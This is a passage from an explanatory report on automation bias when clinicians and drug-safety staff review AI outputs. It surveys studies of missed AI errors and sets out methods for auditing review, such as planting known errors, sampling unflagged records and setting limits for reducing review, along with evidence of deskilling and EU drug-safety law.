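Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over that baseline with a standard model and its explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with a biased model, and explanations did not prevent the drop, according to the summary by the British charity Patient Safety Learning (2023).

The explanations were image-based, which usually means that they highlight the areas of an image that influenced the prediction. Highlighting can expose a crude mistake, for example if the highlighted area lies outside the lungs. It is less useful when the highlighted area is relevant but the prediction is wrong, as when the heart is highlighted for an incorrect diagnosis of heart failure.

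The two effects would cancel out if roughly 28% of patients got biased predictions and the rest got standard ones (4.4 × (1 − w) = 11.3 × w, where w is the share with biased predictions). A hospital could therefore see an average improvement while the software seriously harmed a smaller group of patients, such as those of a particular age. The 28% estimate combines results with and without explanations, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

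The 11.3-point fall isn't a catch rate, because it is measured against the clinicians' own unaided performance and so leaves out mistakes they would have made anyway. It is also an average, so clinicians who resisted the bias offset some of those who followed it.

This experiment is closer to a bedside warning than the other main wrong-advice experiments, because the patients were acutely ill and the clinicians had to decide between several plausible causes. But the clinicians couldn't repeat a measurement, examine the patient or ask a colleague. Those checks might help clinicians on a real ward catch more wrong advice, though interruptions and other patients could make them catch less.

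### Diagnostic advice from a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. The doctors had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, as well as ordinary medical sources. The researchers gave half of the doctors, chosen at random, recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half received the recommendations unchanged. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed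 next steps.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If the scores cover all six cases, and the doctors did equally well on the three with good advice, the whole fall came from the three with errors. The unadjusted fall in correct leading diagnoses in those three would then be about 29 points, twice the 14.4 points in the table.

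NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that use was also voluntary and that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Doctors who never opened the advice could not follow it, so the effect on those who opened it was again larger than the average.

The trial shows that a substantial problem remains after a 20-hour training course, at least in a test where half of one group's recommendations contained serious errors. It doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no group of untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. In a clinic with fewer errors, doctors would meet bad advice less often but might also be less prepared for it.

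The trial is reasonably informative about tools that comment on a clinician's diagnosis, such as Penda's. It is less relevant to an alert based on a few measurements, because such an alert contains no argument that could persuade the doctor.

### Faulty drafts of messages to patients

A language model can also write text for a professional to approve. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). In a simulation, the doctors edited the replies as they saw fit and sent them.

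According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 35% to 45% of the 20 doctors submitted each faulty draft without any edit, and 65% to 75% failed to deal adequately with the error. Yet 75% thought the drafts were safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

Together, the two results also show that editing a draft is poor evidence of checking it thoroughly. If 7 to 9 doctors sent a faulty draft unedited and 13 to 15 left the error in, at least 4 doctors changed something and still missed the mistake. They may have corrected the tone or added a greeting. An organisation that measures careful review by the share of drafts edited would count these doctors as careful reviewers.

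This task resembles work that drug-safety organisations are starting to give to language models, such as summarising case narratives and drafting follow-up letters to reporters. In both settings, a professional approves fluent text and has to compare it with another document to find the errors. The doctors' 18 messages were probably less monotonous than a day's queue of case reports, but the doctors had no second person to check their work, as a company may have for case narratives.

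### Studies that found smaller effects

To measure automation bias in pathology, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate. The AI estimates came from a real detection model that was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others. In each round, participants had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

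Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been right without the software followed it to a wrong answer. An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

However, the 560 include cases in which the software was right and could not have misled anyone. Suppose its estimate was on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 images. The 38 changes would then be 27% of the 140 misleading estimates participants saw. If participants had been right on their own in only 100 of those 140 cases, the changes would be 38% of those 100.

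Participants also followed the software from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side 29 times, fewer than the 38 times it misled them. But the mean distance between their estimates and the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Everyone worked unaided first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Whether the AI helped depends on whether a laboratory cares about the exact percentage or the decision to sequence.

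Most participants moved part of the way towards the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate 0.55. A pathologist who had estimated 20% and then saw 40% might settle on about 30%, which crosses the threshold. Under time pressure, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 negative consultations both with and without the time limit, but the resulting estimates were further off with it, by 27.8 points compared with 19.4.

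Participants relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been confident in their unaided estimates, and more if they felt confident while using it. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when participants used the AI, so a reviewer's confidence in an assisted decision is a poor sign that they have checked it.

Safety reviewers who see a probability, such as a sepsis risk or a predicted causality rating, may shift their judgement in the same gradual way. Counting accepted and rejected outputs would miss those shifts unless they crossed a threshold.

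A lung pathology trial found a much smaller effect. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four senior and four junior pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without it. There were 12 harmful adoptions of AI advice in 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%).

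That is good evidence that this system helped these pathologists, but limited evidence about their ability to catch mistakes. About 8.3% of the assisted readings, or roughly 437, were still wrong. A harmful adoption usually means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. If it means that here, the 12 cases leave out mistakes that a pathologist would have made anyway and the software failed to prevent. They also leave out right AI answers that the pathologist rejected. Calculating a catch rate would require the number of cases in which the AI was wrong.

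Both pathology studies used errors made by real models. Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to notice. Real models also tend to fail on difficult images, where pathologists are more likely to be wrong too.

### Why the results differ so much

Much of the spread comes from what each study divides by:

| Study | AI outputs that were wrong | Result | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of the test set | 54–80% of answers wrong | Wrong suggestions |
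| Biro and colleagues | 22% of drafts | 65–75% of errors not dealt with | Wrong drafts |
| Qazi and colleagues | Half, in one group | Score 11.6 points lower | All cases |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors in about half of images | 7% changed from right to wrong | All assisted estimates |
| Guo and colleagues | Errors of a real, accurate model | 0.2% harmful adoptions | All assisted readings |

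One reviewer can produce figures at both ends of this range. For example, a reviewer might check 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and accept 60 of the wrong ones. Working alone, the reviewer would have been right about 42 of those 60. The acceptance rate for wrong outputs is 60%, but the 42 negative consultations are 4.2% of all outputs. If the AI erred in 0.5% of cases instead of 10%, the same behaviour would give negative consultations in about 0.2% of all outputs.

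The AI's error rate also affects how carefully people check, which is why Dratsch's ten correct suggestions at the start matter. None of these studies varied only the error rate, so they can't show how strong that effect is.

Difficulty matters because reviewers can correct only the errors they recognise. Checking an AI's claim against a date in the record is easier than choosing between two neighbouring categories on a mammogram. Difficulty probably partly explains why very experienced readers resisted false marks on the brain scans but answered wrongly more than half the time when the AI's suggestions on the mammograms were wrong.

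Expertise reduced reliance on AI in the mammography, aneurysm and tumour-cell studies, but findings elsewhere conflict. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies of people using AI and found that results disagreed even among studies of similar systems, in which the AI suggested an answer and an expert decided whether to take it. They suspect that the conflict comes from poorly described tasks, artificial settings and too few tests with intended users. In their survey, realistic tasks and domain experts were associated with less bias. This pattern is plausible because a specialist with a full record has more grounds for disagreement than a volunteer with an isolated image, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish it.

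The quality of advice may matter more than whether it comes from a machine. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Clinicians did worse when the advice was wrong, whichever label it had. This suggests that some of what studies call automation bias is ordinary trust in an adviser, which would also affect a junior reviewer who receives a senior colleague's opinion first.

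### People and AI compared with either one alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. These losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

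The combined-error formula helps explain this. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and a reviewer is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is. The final error rate is 20% if the reviewer ignores the AI and 10% if the reviewer accepts every AI answer. To get below 10%, the reviewer has to recognise when to overrule the AI, and someone who is worse at the task will often be worse at that too.

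*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine who had a language model with others who used only conventional resources. The study planted no errors. The model alone scored higher than the doctors, so those who had access to it left some of its good advice unused, as health workers did in the Kano clinics.

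Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which erroneous decision support made a wrong clinical decision 26% more likely, across fields such as electrocardiogram reading and prescribing. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who errs in 20% of cases without advice would err in about 25% with wrong advice.

These averages don't settle whether staff should review safety alerts, because the relevant comparison depends on the task. A hospital usually can't let a sepsis model give antibiotics by itself, so the useful comparison is often between staff with the alert and staff without it. Vaccaro's finding that people do better with AI than alone supports using the alert here. The comparison with AI alone matters more for work that software could finish by itself, such as removing duplicate reports.

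### Applying the catch rates to safety alerts

In most of the experiments, the AI was right more often than not, whereas many safety alert systems produce mostly false alerts. Only 12% of the Epic sepsis alerts in the 2021 test and 8.5% of the surgical infection flags at Stanford were correct. A reviewer who sees ten false flags for each real one expects to reject most of them, and so would probably accept a smaller share of false alerts than reviewers did in the mammography experiments. The greater danger is that the reviewer will reject a real alert.

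In the hospital example, the reviewer rejected 90% of false flags, and 59% of the confirmed flags were real injuries. If the reviewer rejected only 30%, about the catch rate for the faulty messages, 3,465 false flags would remain alongside the 720 real ones, and only 17% of the confirmed flags would be real.

Evidence from actual care is scarce, but it suggests that clinicians don't catch every error with real patients either. At Penda's clinics in 2024, clinicians kept about 42% of the language model's actively harmful recommendations out of their final notes. That is better than most of the results for planted errors, though the recommendations, clinicians and task all differed.

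Simulations are closer to ward work than written cases are. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians examined a mannequin and its data for six patients with sepsis, then prescribed fluids and a drug to support blood pressure, with AI advice that was either safe or unsafe. An experimenter played the nurse. Before the experiment, other doctors tried the cases and agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of the advice as safe or unsafe. Without this check, participants could be credited with catching an error when they had rejected defensible advice.

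The experiments on missed cancers may apply more directly than those on false findings. In the hospital example, a flag is right 14% of the time, but an unflagged admission is free of injury 99.8% of the time. Staff who work with such a program have good reason to doubt its alerts and to assume that unflagged admissions are free of injury, but the 94,250 unflagged admissions include 200 injuries that the program missed.

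## Arranging and auditing the review

Reviewers accept many wrong outputs, and ordinary work records rarely show which ones. An organisation can change what its reviewers see, when they see it and who checks their decisions. It then has to measure whether the reviewers catch more mistakes, because each change takes time and some replace one kind of error with another.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

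Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Recording their own judgement first should reduce this, and it also lets the organisation measure how well they review without the AI. The software can then show the AI's answer to every reviewer, or only to those who disagree with it.

The evidence conflicts on whether reviewers are more accurate when they see the AI's advice before or after forming their own opinion. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, describe two earlier experiments. In one, physicians diagnosed cases more accurately when the advice came after their first diagnosis. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's reading of an X-ray from the start. Radiologists who gave their own opinion first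 rarely revised it, so they gained little from good advice.

Kim and colleagues measured trust in an AI among 50 US pharmacists who checked whether the pills in a photographed bottle matched a reference image. In one arrangement, the AI's assessment was on the screen throughout. In another, it appeared only if the pharmacist's decision contradicted it. The pharmacists rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each bottle. When the AI rejected a correctly filled bottle, trust fell about 2 points more if the assessment had appeared as an interruption than if it had been on the screen throughout. That is a small loss for one bottle, but users could stop paying attention to software that often interrupts with bad advice.

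Safety alerts are harder to hide from reviewers than advice, because a record that arrives in a review queue must have been flagged. A hospital can remove that clue by mixing in unflagged records. If these made up a fifth of the queue, the reviewers in the earlier example would read about 1,440 of them alongside the 5,750 flagged ones, adding 120 hours at five minutes each. A hospital can't hold back a sepsis warning until the nurse has formed an opinion, since the warning is meant to prompt one, but a doctor can examine the patient before opening the software's suggested treatment.

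### Showing the source passages

Reviewers are more likely to check a claim if they can open the source sentence with one click. In the immunotherapy study, the assisted reviewers saw source passages and did better than the unassisted pair. But they also saw the AI's answer, so the study can't show whether the passages helped. A better test would give two groups the same AI answers, some of them wrong, and show the source passages to only one group.

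The main risk is that the software chooses which passages the reviewer sees. In the hip-replacement example, it might display the fall in haemoglobin and the surgeon's note about expected blood loss, but not the nurse's entry about black stools. Both passages would be genuine, but a reviewer who read only those would wrongly close the case. A hospital can reduce this risk by asking reviewers to open a part of the record that the software didn't cite, such as the drug chart, though this uses some of the time the passages saved.

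### Showing uncertainty

Software can also display a confidence estimate for each output, so that reviewers can spend more time on doubtful ones. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 US pharmacists on a similar pill-checking task. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI. Half of the pharmacists, chosen at random, saw only whether features such as colour and imprint matched. The others also saw a chart of the model's predicted probabilities.

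| What the AI advised | Correct without AI | Correct with AI, no uncertainty shown | Correct with AI and uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a wrong drug (good advice) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Approving a wrong drug (bad advice) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Approving the right drug (good advice) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rejecting the right drug (bad advice) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

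Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects pharmacists against advice to approve a wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice, so the difference is between 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the uncertainty chart and 23 out of 30 without it. The evidence that pharmacists with the chart rejected more wrong drugs after good advice is stronger, because it comes from 330 decisions in each group. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with the chart, at 93.1% compared with 94.2%, because pharmacists rejected more correctly filled bottles.

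The balance between wrong drugs caught and unnecessary rejections changes at realistic error rates. Suppose a pharmacy fills 10,000 bottles, 1.5% of them with the wrong drug, and the AI's advice is right 98.5% of the time. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the experiment, showing them the AI's uncertainty would catch about 6 more wrong drugs but cause about 490 more unnecessary rejections. That may still be worthwhile, since a second look takes little time and a wrong drug can kill.

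Pharmacists who saw the chart also decided faster in most situations. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* found that showing uncertainty information increased their trust in the AI's recommendations. More trust helps only if the model is usually right when it is confident, so an organisation has to check the displayed probabilities against real results before relying on them.

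### Withholding doubtful outputs

If wrong advice misleads people, one remedy is to withhold advice when the software is likely to be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction. They have often tested it by simulation, assuming that people who get no advice decide as they would if the software didn't exist.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, checked this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients, and decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions or to see a message in place of the potentially harmful ones, saying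 that the model deferred to them. The results are for the conditions on which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left 42 untreated when the model deferred to them and 31 when they worked without it.

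They may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean that. Or the predictions still visible may have drawn their attention to the other diagnoses. An earlier experiment in wildlife conservation, which withheld either all of the AI's output or none, found that withholding reduced the harm from wrong advice. This suggests that showing only some of the predictions may be the problem.

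With AI, the share of treatments missed rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 points among the others. Experience with such software may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups.

The experiment probably makes the method look better in one respect than it would in practice. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of those they withheld were right. Real software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and withhold more right ones.

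A sepsis program that withholds doubtful scores could create the same problem if clinicians take a missing score to mean low risk. Labeling the score "not assessed" is safer than leaving it blank, but clinicians in the experiment missed more treatments even though they saw an explicit message. A hospital should therefore count both missed cases and false alarms before and after the change.

### A second reader

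A second reader can catch the first reader's mistakes, provided the two don't make the same ones. The two assisted reviewers in the immunotherapy study seemed to share about half of their errors. The second reader should therefore see neither the AI's answer nor the first reader's decision.

Reading everything twice doubles the cost, so an organisation may choose to repeat only some decisions. In the hospital example, the first reviewer confirmed 1,215 flags and dismissed 4,535. Suppose a second reader is also right about 90% of real and false flags, makes independent mistakes and has the final word:

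| What the second reader checks | Extra time | Real events kept | False flags kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 720 | 495 |
| Confirmed flags | 101 hours | 648 | 50 |
| Dismissed flags | 378 hours | 792 | 941 |

Checking the confirmed flags takes little work and leaves far fewer false flags, but it loses 72 real injuries. Checking the dismissed flags recovers 72 injuries but almost doubles the number of false flags. A hospital that publishes its rate of harm may prefer the first arrangement, while one looking for dangerous practices may prefer the second. Adding a third person to settle disagreements could improve both results but would take more work.

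### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch AI errors by putting known errors among their ordinary work. The auditor takes cases whose correct answers experts have already settled, attaches a wrong AI output to some and a correct one to the rest, and places them all in the queue unmarked. The correct outputs are needed to measure how often reviewers override the software when it is right.

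The planted errors should resemble the software's own. In 93% of its mistakes on the pill images that Kim and colleagues used, the AI confused medicines of the same colour and shape. An auditor who planted a red capsule in place of a white tablet would get a high catch rate, but it would be a poor measure of how often reviewers catch ordinary mistakes. Known past errors are a good source, although they leave out the errors nobody has noticed.

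Small audits give imprecise results. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. If they catch 140 of 200, the rate is the same but the interval is narrower, about 63% to 76%. The auditor should plant important errors of both kinds, false reports of injury and missed injuries, because reviewers may be good at rejecting false reports but poor at noticing what the software missed.

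Staff should know that audits with planted cases take place, and the auditor must remove every planted case before it reaches a safety database or a patient's record. False sepsis warnings on a working ward would take nurses away from real patients, so hospitals should use simulations or past cases instead.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. The usual explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something.

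Reviewers may check less carefully when errors are rare, but experiments can hide this effect because researchers need enough errors to study. The pill-recognition model that Lester's group used was 98.46% accurate, but the researchers selected images that lowered its accuracy to 79%. Each pharmacist then saw 18 wrong recommendations in 100 bottles. An average US community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so at the model's real accuracy the pharmacy's staff would see at most about 19 wrong recommendations. Pharmacists there might check less carefully than those in the experiment did.

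As an algorithm improves, its easy mistakes also tend to disappear first. The remaining mistakes are more often difficult for people too, and reviewers have more reason to trust the software.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewers catch 70% of them, leaving 300. A new version makes 100 errors, but reviewers catch 30%, leaving 70. Patients are still much better off with the new version, though review contributes far less. Staff used to find one error in every 14 outputs they checked, and now find one in every 333.

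Planted errors may help keep reviewers alert because they make errors less rare. For the same reason, a queue with many planted errors can overstate the share of errors that reviewers normally catch. Spreading the planted errors over several months gives a more realistic figure but takes longer.

### Sampling what the software did not flag

Planted errors test the reviewers, but someone also has to look for real events that the software missed. In the hospital example, the 94,250 unflagged admissions contain 200 injuries, about 2.1 in every 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about two on average, and there is a 12% chance that it will contain none.

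Two cases are too few for a useful estimate. If the true number of missed injuries is 200, the standard error of an estimate from 1,000 random records is

94,250 × √(0.00212 × 0.99788 / 1,000) ≈ 137

After finding two missed injuries, the hospital could say only that the software had probably missed between 23 and 680 in total, so its sensitivity was probably between 54% and 97%.

Many programs give each record a risk score and flag those above a threshold, so missed events often have scores just below it. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged records contain 160 of the 200 missed injuries, and the other 89,250 contain 40. The hospital samples 500 records from each group:

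| Sample of 1,000 records | Missed injuries it should find | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All chosen at random | 2 | 137 |
| 500 from the highest scores, 500 from the rest | 16 | 93 |

The auditor finds eight times as many injuries with the second sample, which gives the developers far more to learn from, and the estimate of the total is more precise. To calculate the total, the auditor has to weight the groups differently, because each injury in the high-scoring sample represents 10 in that group, while each one in the other sample represents about 179.

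Sampling only high-scoring records would be a mistake, because the software may give a very low score to a patient whose unusual injury it fails to recognise. Even if reviewers found no injuries in 500 low-scoring records, there could still be more than 500 in that group. Incident reports, complaints and unexpected deaths can reveal injuries regardless of the score. If the software uses a simple rule, the hospital can instead sample patients just below the limit, such as those whose haemoglobin fell by 20–25% when the limit is 25%.

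Reviewing unflagged records is slow because the reviewer has no alert to start from. Reviewers in trigger-tool studies usually get 20 minutes per record, and at that rate 1,000 records take about 333 hours. Reviewers will also miss some injuries, so their estimate of how many the AI missed is likely to be too low.

### What a low disagreement rate means

Most systems can easily record how often reviewers reject the AI's answer. Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues report this rate for a language-model system that helps find safety evidence in published papers. Their study, *Human-in-the-loop AI-assisted full text review for safety evidence identification*, appears in the abstracts for the 2026 European conference of ISPOR, a society for health economics and outcomes research.

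The researchers chose about 100 papers on each of five medicines. For each paper, the system answered screening questions, explained its reasoning, highlighted supporting passages and suggested a final decision. One experienced reviewer then accepted or rejected the suggestions. The reviewer disagreed with 0% to 2% of the answers, depending on the question, and the system's sensitivity and specificity were both above 98%.

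These figures can't show whether the system was accurate or the reviewer deferred to it, because the reviewer saw the system's answers before deciding, and those decisions were also the reference standard. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the reviewer corrects all 10. The disagreement rate is 1%. If 100 are wrong and the reviewer corrects only 10, the rate is still 1%, and the AI appears 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate.

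The study's reported accuracy of 97.87% is also a problem, because it is lower than both the sensitivity (98.77%) and the specificity (98.22%). Accuracy is a weighted average of those two, so a single set of decisions can't produce all three figures. They may be averages across the five medicines.

A reviewer may agree with the AI because it is right or because they defer to it. To find out which, the organisation can ask a second reviewer to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. If the second reviewer disagrees with the AI much more often, the first is probably accepting too many of its wrong answers. The organisation can also plant errors and check whether reviewers catch them. The rate at which reviewers disagree with the AI is still useful for spotting changes. A sudden rise after a software update may mean that the new version is worse, and a reviewer who disagrees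 far less than colleagues on similar cases may be reading too quickly.

### Building a realistic test set

Organisations also need test cases before they buy a program or change how people review its alerts. In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn that tests make software look too good when they have an unrealistic balance between events and non-events or lack difficult positive cases. The unrealistic balance is why some diagnostic-error triggers did so well on balanced test sets.

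The sensitivity of duplicate detection depends heavily on the share of difficult cases. Two reports of the same patient are easy to match if they give the same birth date, medicine and event, but harder if one lacks the birth date and the other gives only a brand name. Suppose a program finds 99% of easy duplicates and 30% of difficult ones. Its sensitivity is 92% on a test set in which a tenth of the duplicates are difficult, but 64.5% in a database where half of them are.

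Difficult cases are hard to collect because methods for finding duplicates mostly find easy ones. Searching in several ways helps, as does following up duplicates that assessors discover by chance months later.

Noren and colleagues also recommend setting targets that reflect the consequences of each kind of error. In the hospital example, suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% but lowers specificity from 95% to 85%. The program then finds 100 more injuries but raises 9,900 more false flags. The change is worthwhile only if finding one more injury justifies reading 99 more false flags, which takes a little over eight hours.

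They propose examining individual cases in a structured way alongside the statistics, and apply this to three drug-safety programs: one that finds reports about pregnancy, one that detects duplicates and one that removes people's names. Two programs with the same sensitivity can fail in very different ways. One might miss injuries scattered across the hospital, while the other misses nearly all injuries in children because their normal test results differ from those of adults. Someone who read the missed cases would see the pattern and could send children's records for full review.

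### Loss of skill

Even a well-designed review may weaken if people get less practice working without the software. The first direct evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

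Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Advanced adenomas are more dangerous, and the number found per examination did not change.

The study was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that season, other differences between patients or a longer trend could still explain it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise advised against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. In their reply to published letters, Budzyń and two of his colleagues describe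 the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
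|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss remains possible. The Polish study's adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 is below that interval.

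Both studies may be right because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without AI again. The studies also counted different growths, and three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did at most 25 examinations each in the last period. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports better later results among doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six doctors.

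Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that some change in skills is reasonable, because doctors who search less for polyps may pay more attention to other parts of the examination. The change becomes dangerous if nobody keeps the skills needed when the software fails. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off.

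Safety reviewers could lose a similar skill. A chart reviewer who reads only flagged records gets little practice at finding harm without an alert. Reading the sample of unflagged records would give the reviewer some practice, and the results would show whether the reviewer was getting worse at this. The colonoscopy studies don't show whether this decline happens in chart review, or how quickly.

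### Reducing, restoring or stopping review

An organisation can check some outputs without checking them all. Suppose software assigns 10,000 standard terms a month and gets 100 wrong. Staff who check every term catch 40 errors but wrongly change 20 correct terms. At a minute per term, they spend 167 hours reducing the number of errors from 100 to 80.

If 80 of the 100 errors are among the 2,000 terms with the software's lowest confidence scores, staff could check only those. If reviewers caught half of these errors, they would again correct 40. At the same override rate, they would wrongly change only about 4 terms, for a net reduction of about 36 errors in 33 hours. Checking fewer terms would therefore give a better result, as long as the confidence scores identify most of the errors.

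Before reducing review, the organisation should set the highest error rate it will accept. If it checks a random sample and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the sample size (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs are wrong, it would need to check 3,000 with no errors found. If its reviewers notice only half of all errors, it would need to check 6,000.

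The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error can do and whether anyone can reverse it. Wrongly merging two reports as duplicates may do little damage if both originals remain available and someone checks merges before closing a signal. Permanently deleting one of the reports is more serious.

CIOMS's advice on software changes and failures, together with its call for a risk assessment before people leave a major process, supports rules such as these:

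| What the organisation finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Errors stay below the agreed limit and are easy to reverse | Checks doubtful outputs and a random sample |
| The software, the data or the range of medicines changes | Restores full review of the outputs affected |
| Sampled errors exceed the limit | Restores full review until it has found and fixed the cause |
| Reviewers do more harm than good on a low-risk task | Stops routine review of that task but keeps sampling |
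| Reviewers miss dangerous errors that no other check would catch | Stops using the software for that task |

The organisation should set these limits before it sees the results, because managers who want to keep the time savings have a reason to dismiss a month of poor results. It also has to keep enough trained reviewers to restore full review at short notice. In the hospital example, a second reading of the 5,750 flags would take 480 hours of reviewer time.

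Clinicians at the bedside still have to decide on treatment, so the hospital has fewer choices. It can change which alerts appear and who sees them first. A ward that silences the least reliable tenth of its sepsis warnings should follow the patients whose warnings it silenced for several weeks, since no alert will prompt staff to examine them.

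## Who is responsible and what must be recorded

Organisations choose many of their own arrangements for review, but the law imposes some duties. Guidance explains how a regulator or expert group thinks people should do the work, and an organisation may use another method if it still meets the law. For drug safety in Europe, the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Questions & answers on signal management* describes the agency's good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) as the principal guidance for complying with the legal requirements.

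### European law on drug-safety signals

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* is binding in every EU member state. It requires companies with authorised medicines to monitor the reports in EudraVigilance and use them together with their other sources. The regulation doesn't mention AI, so a company has the same duty whether an employee or a program screens the reports.

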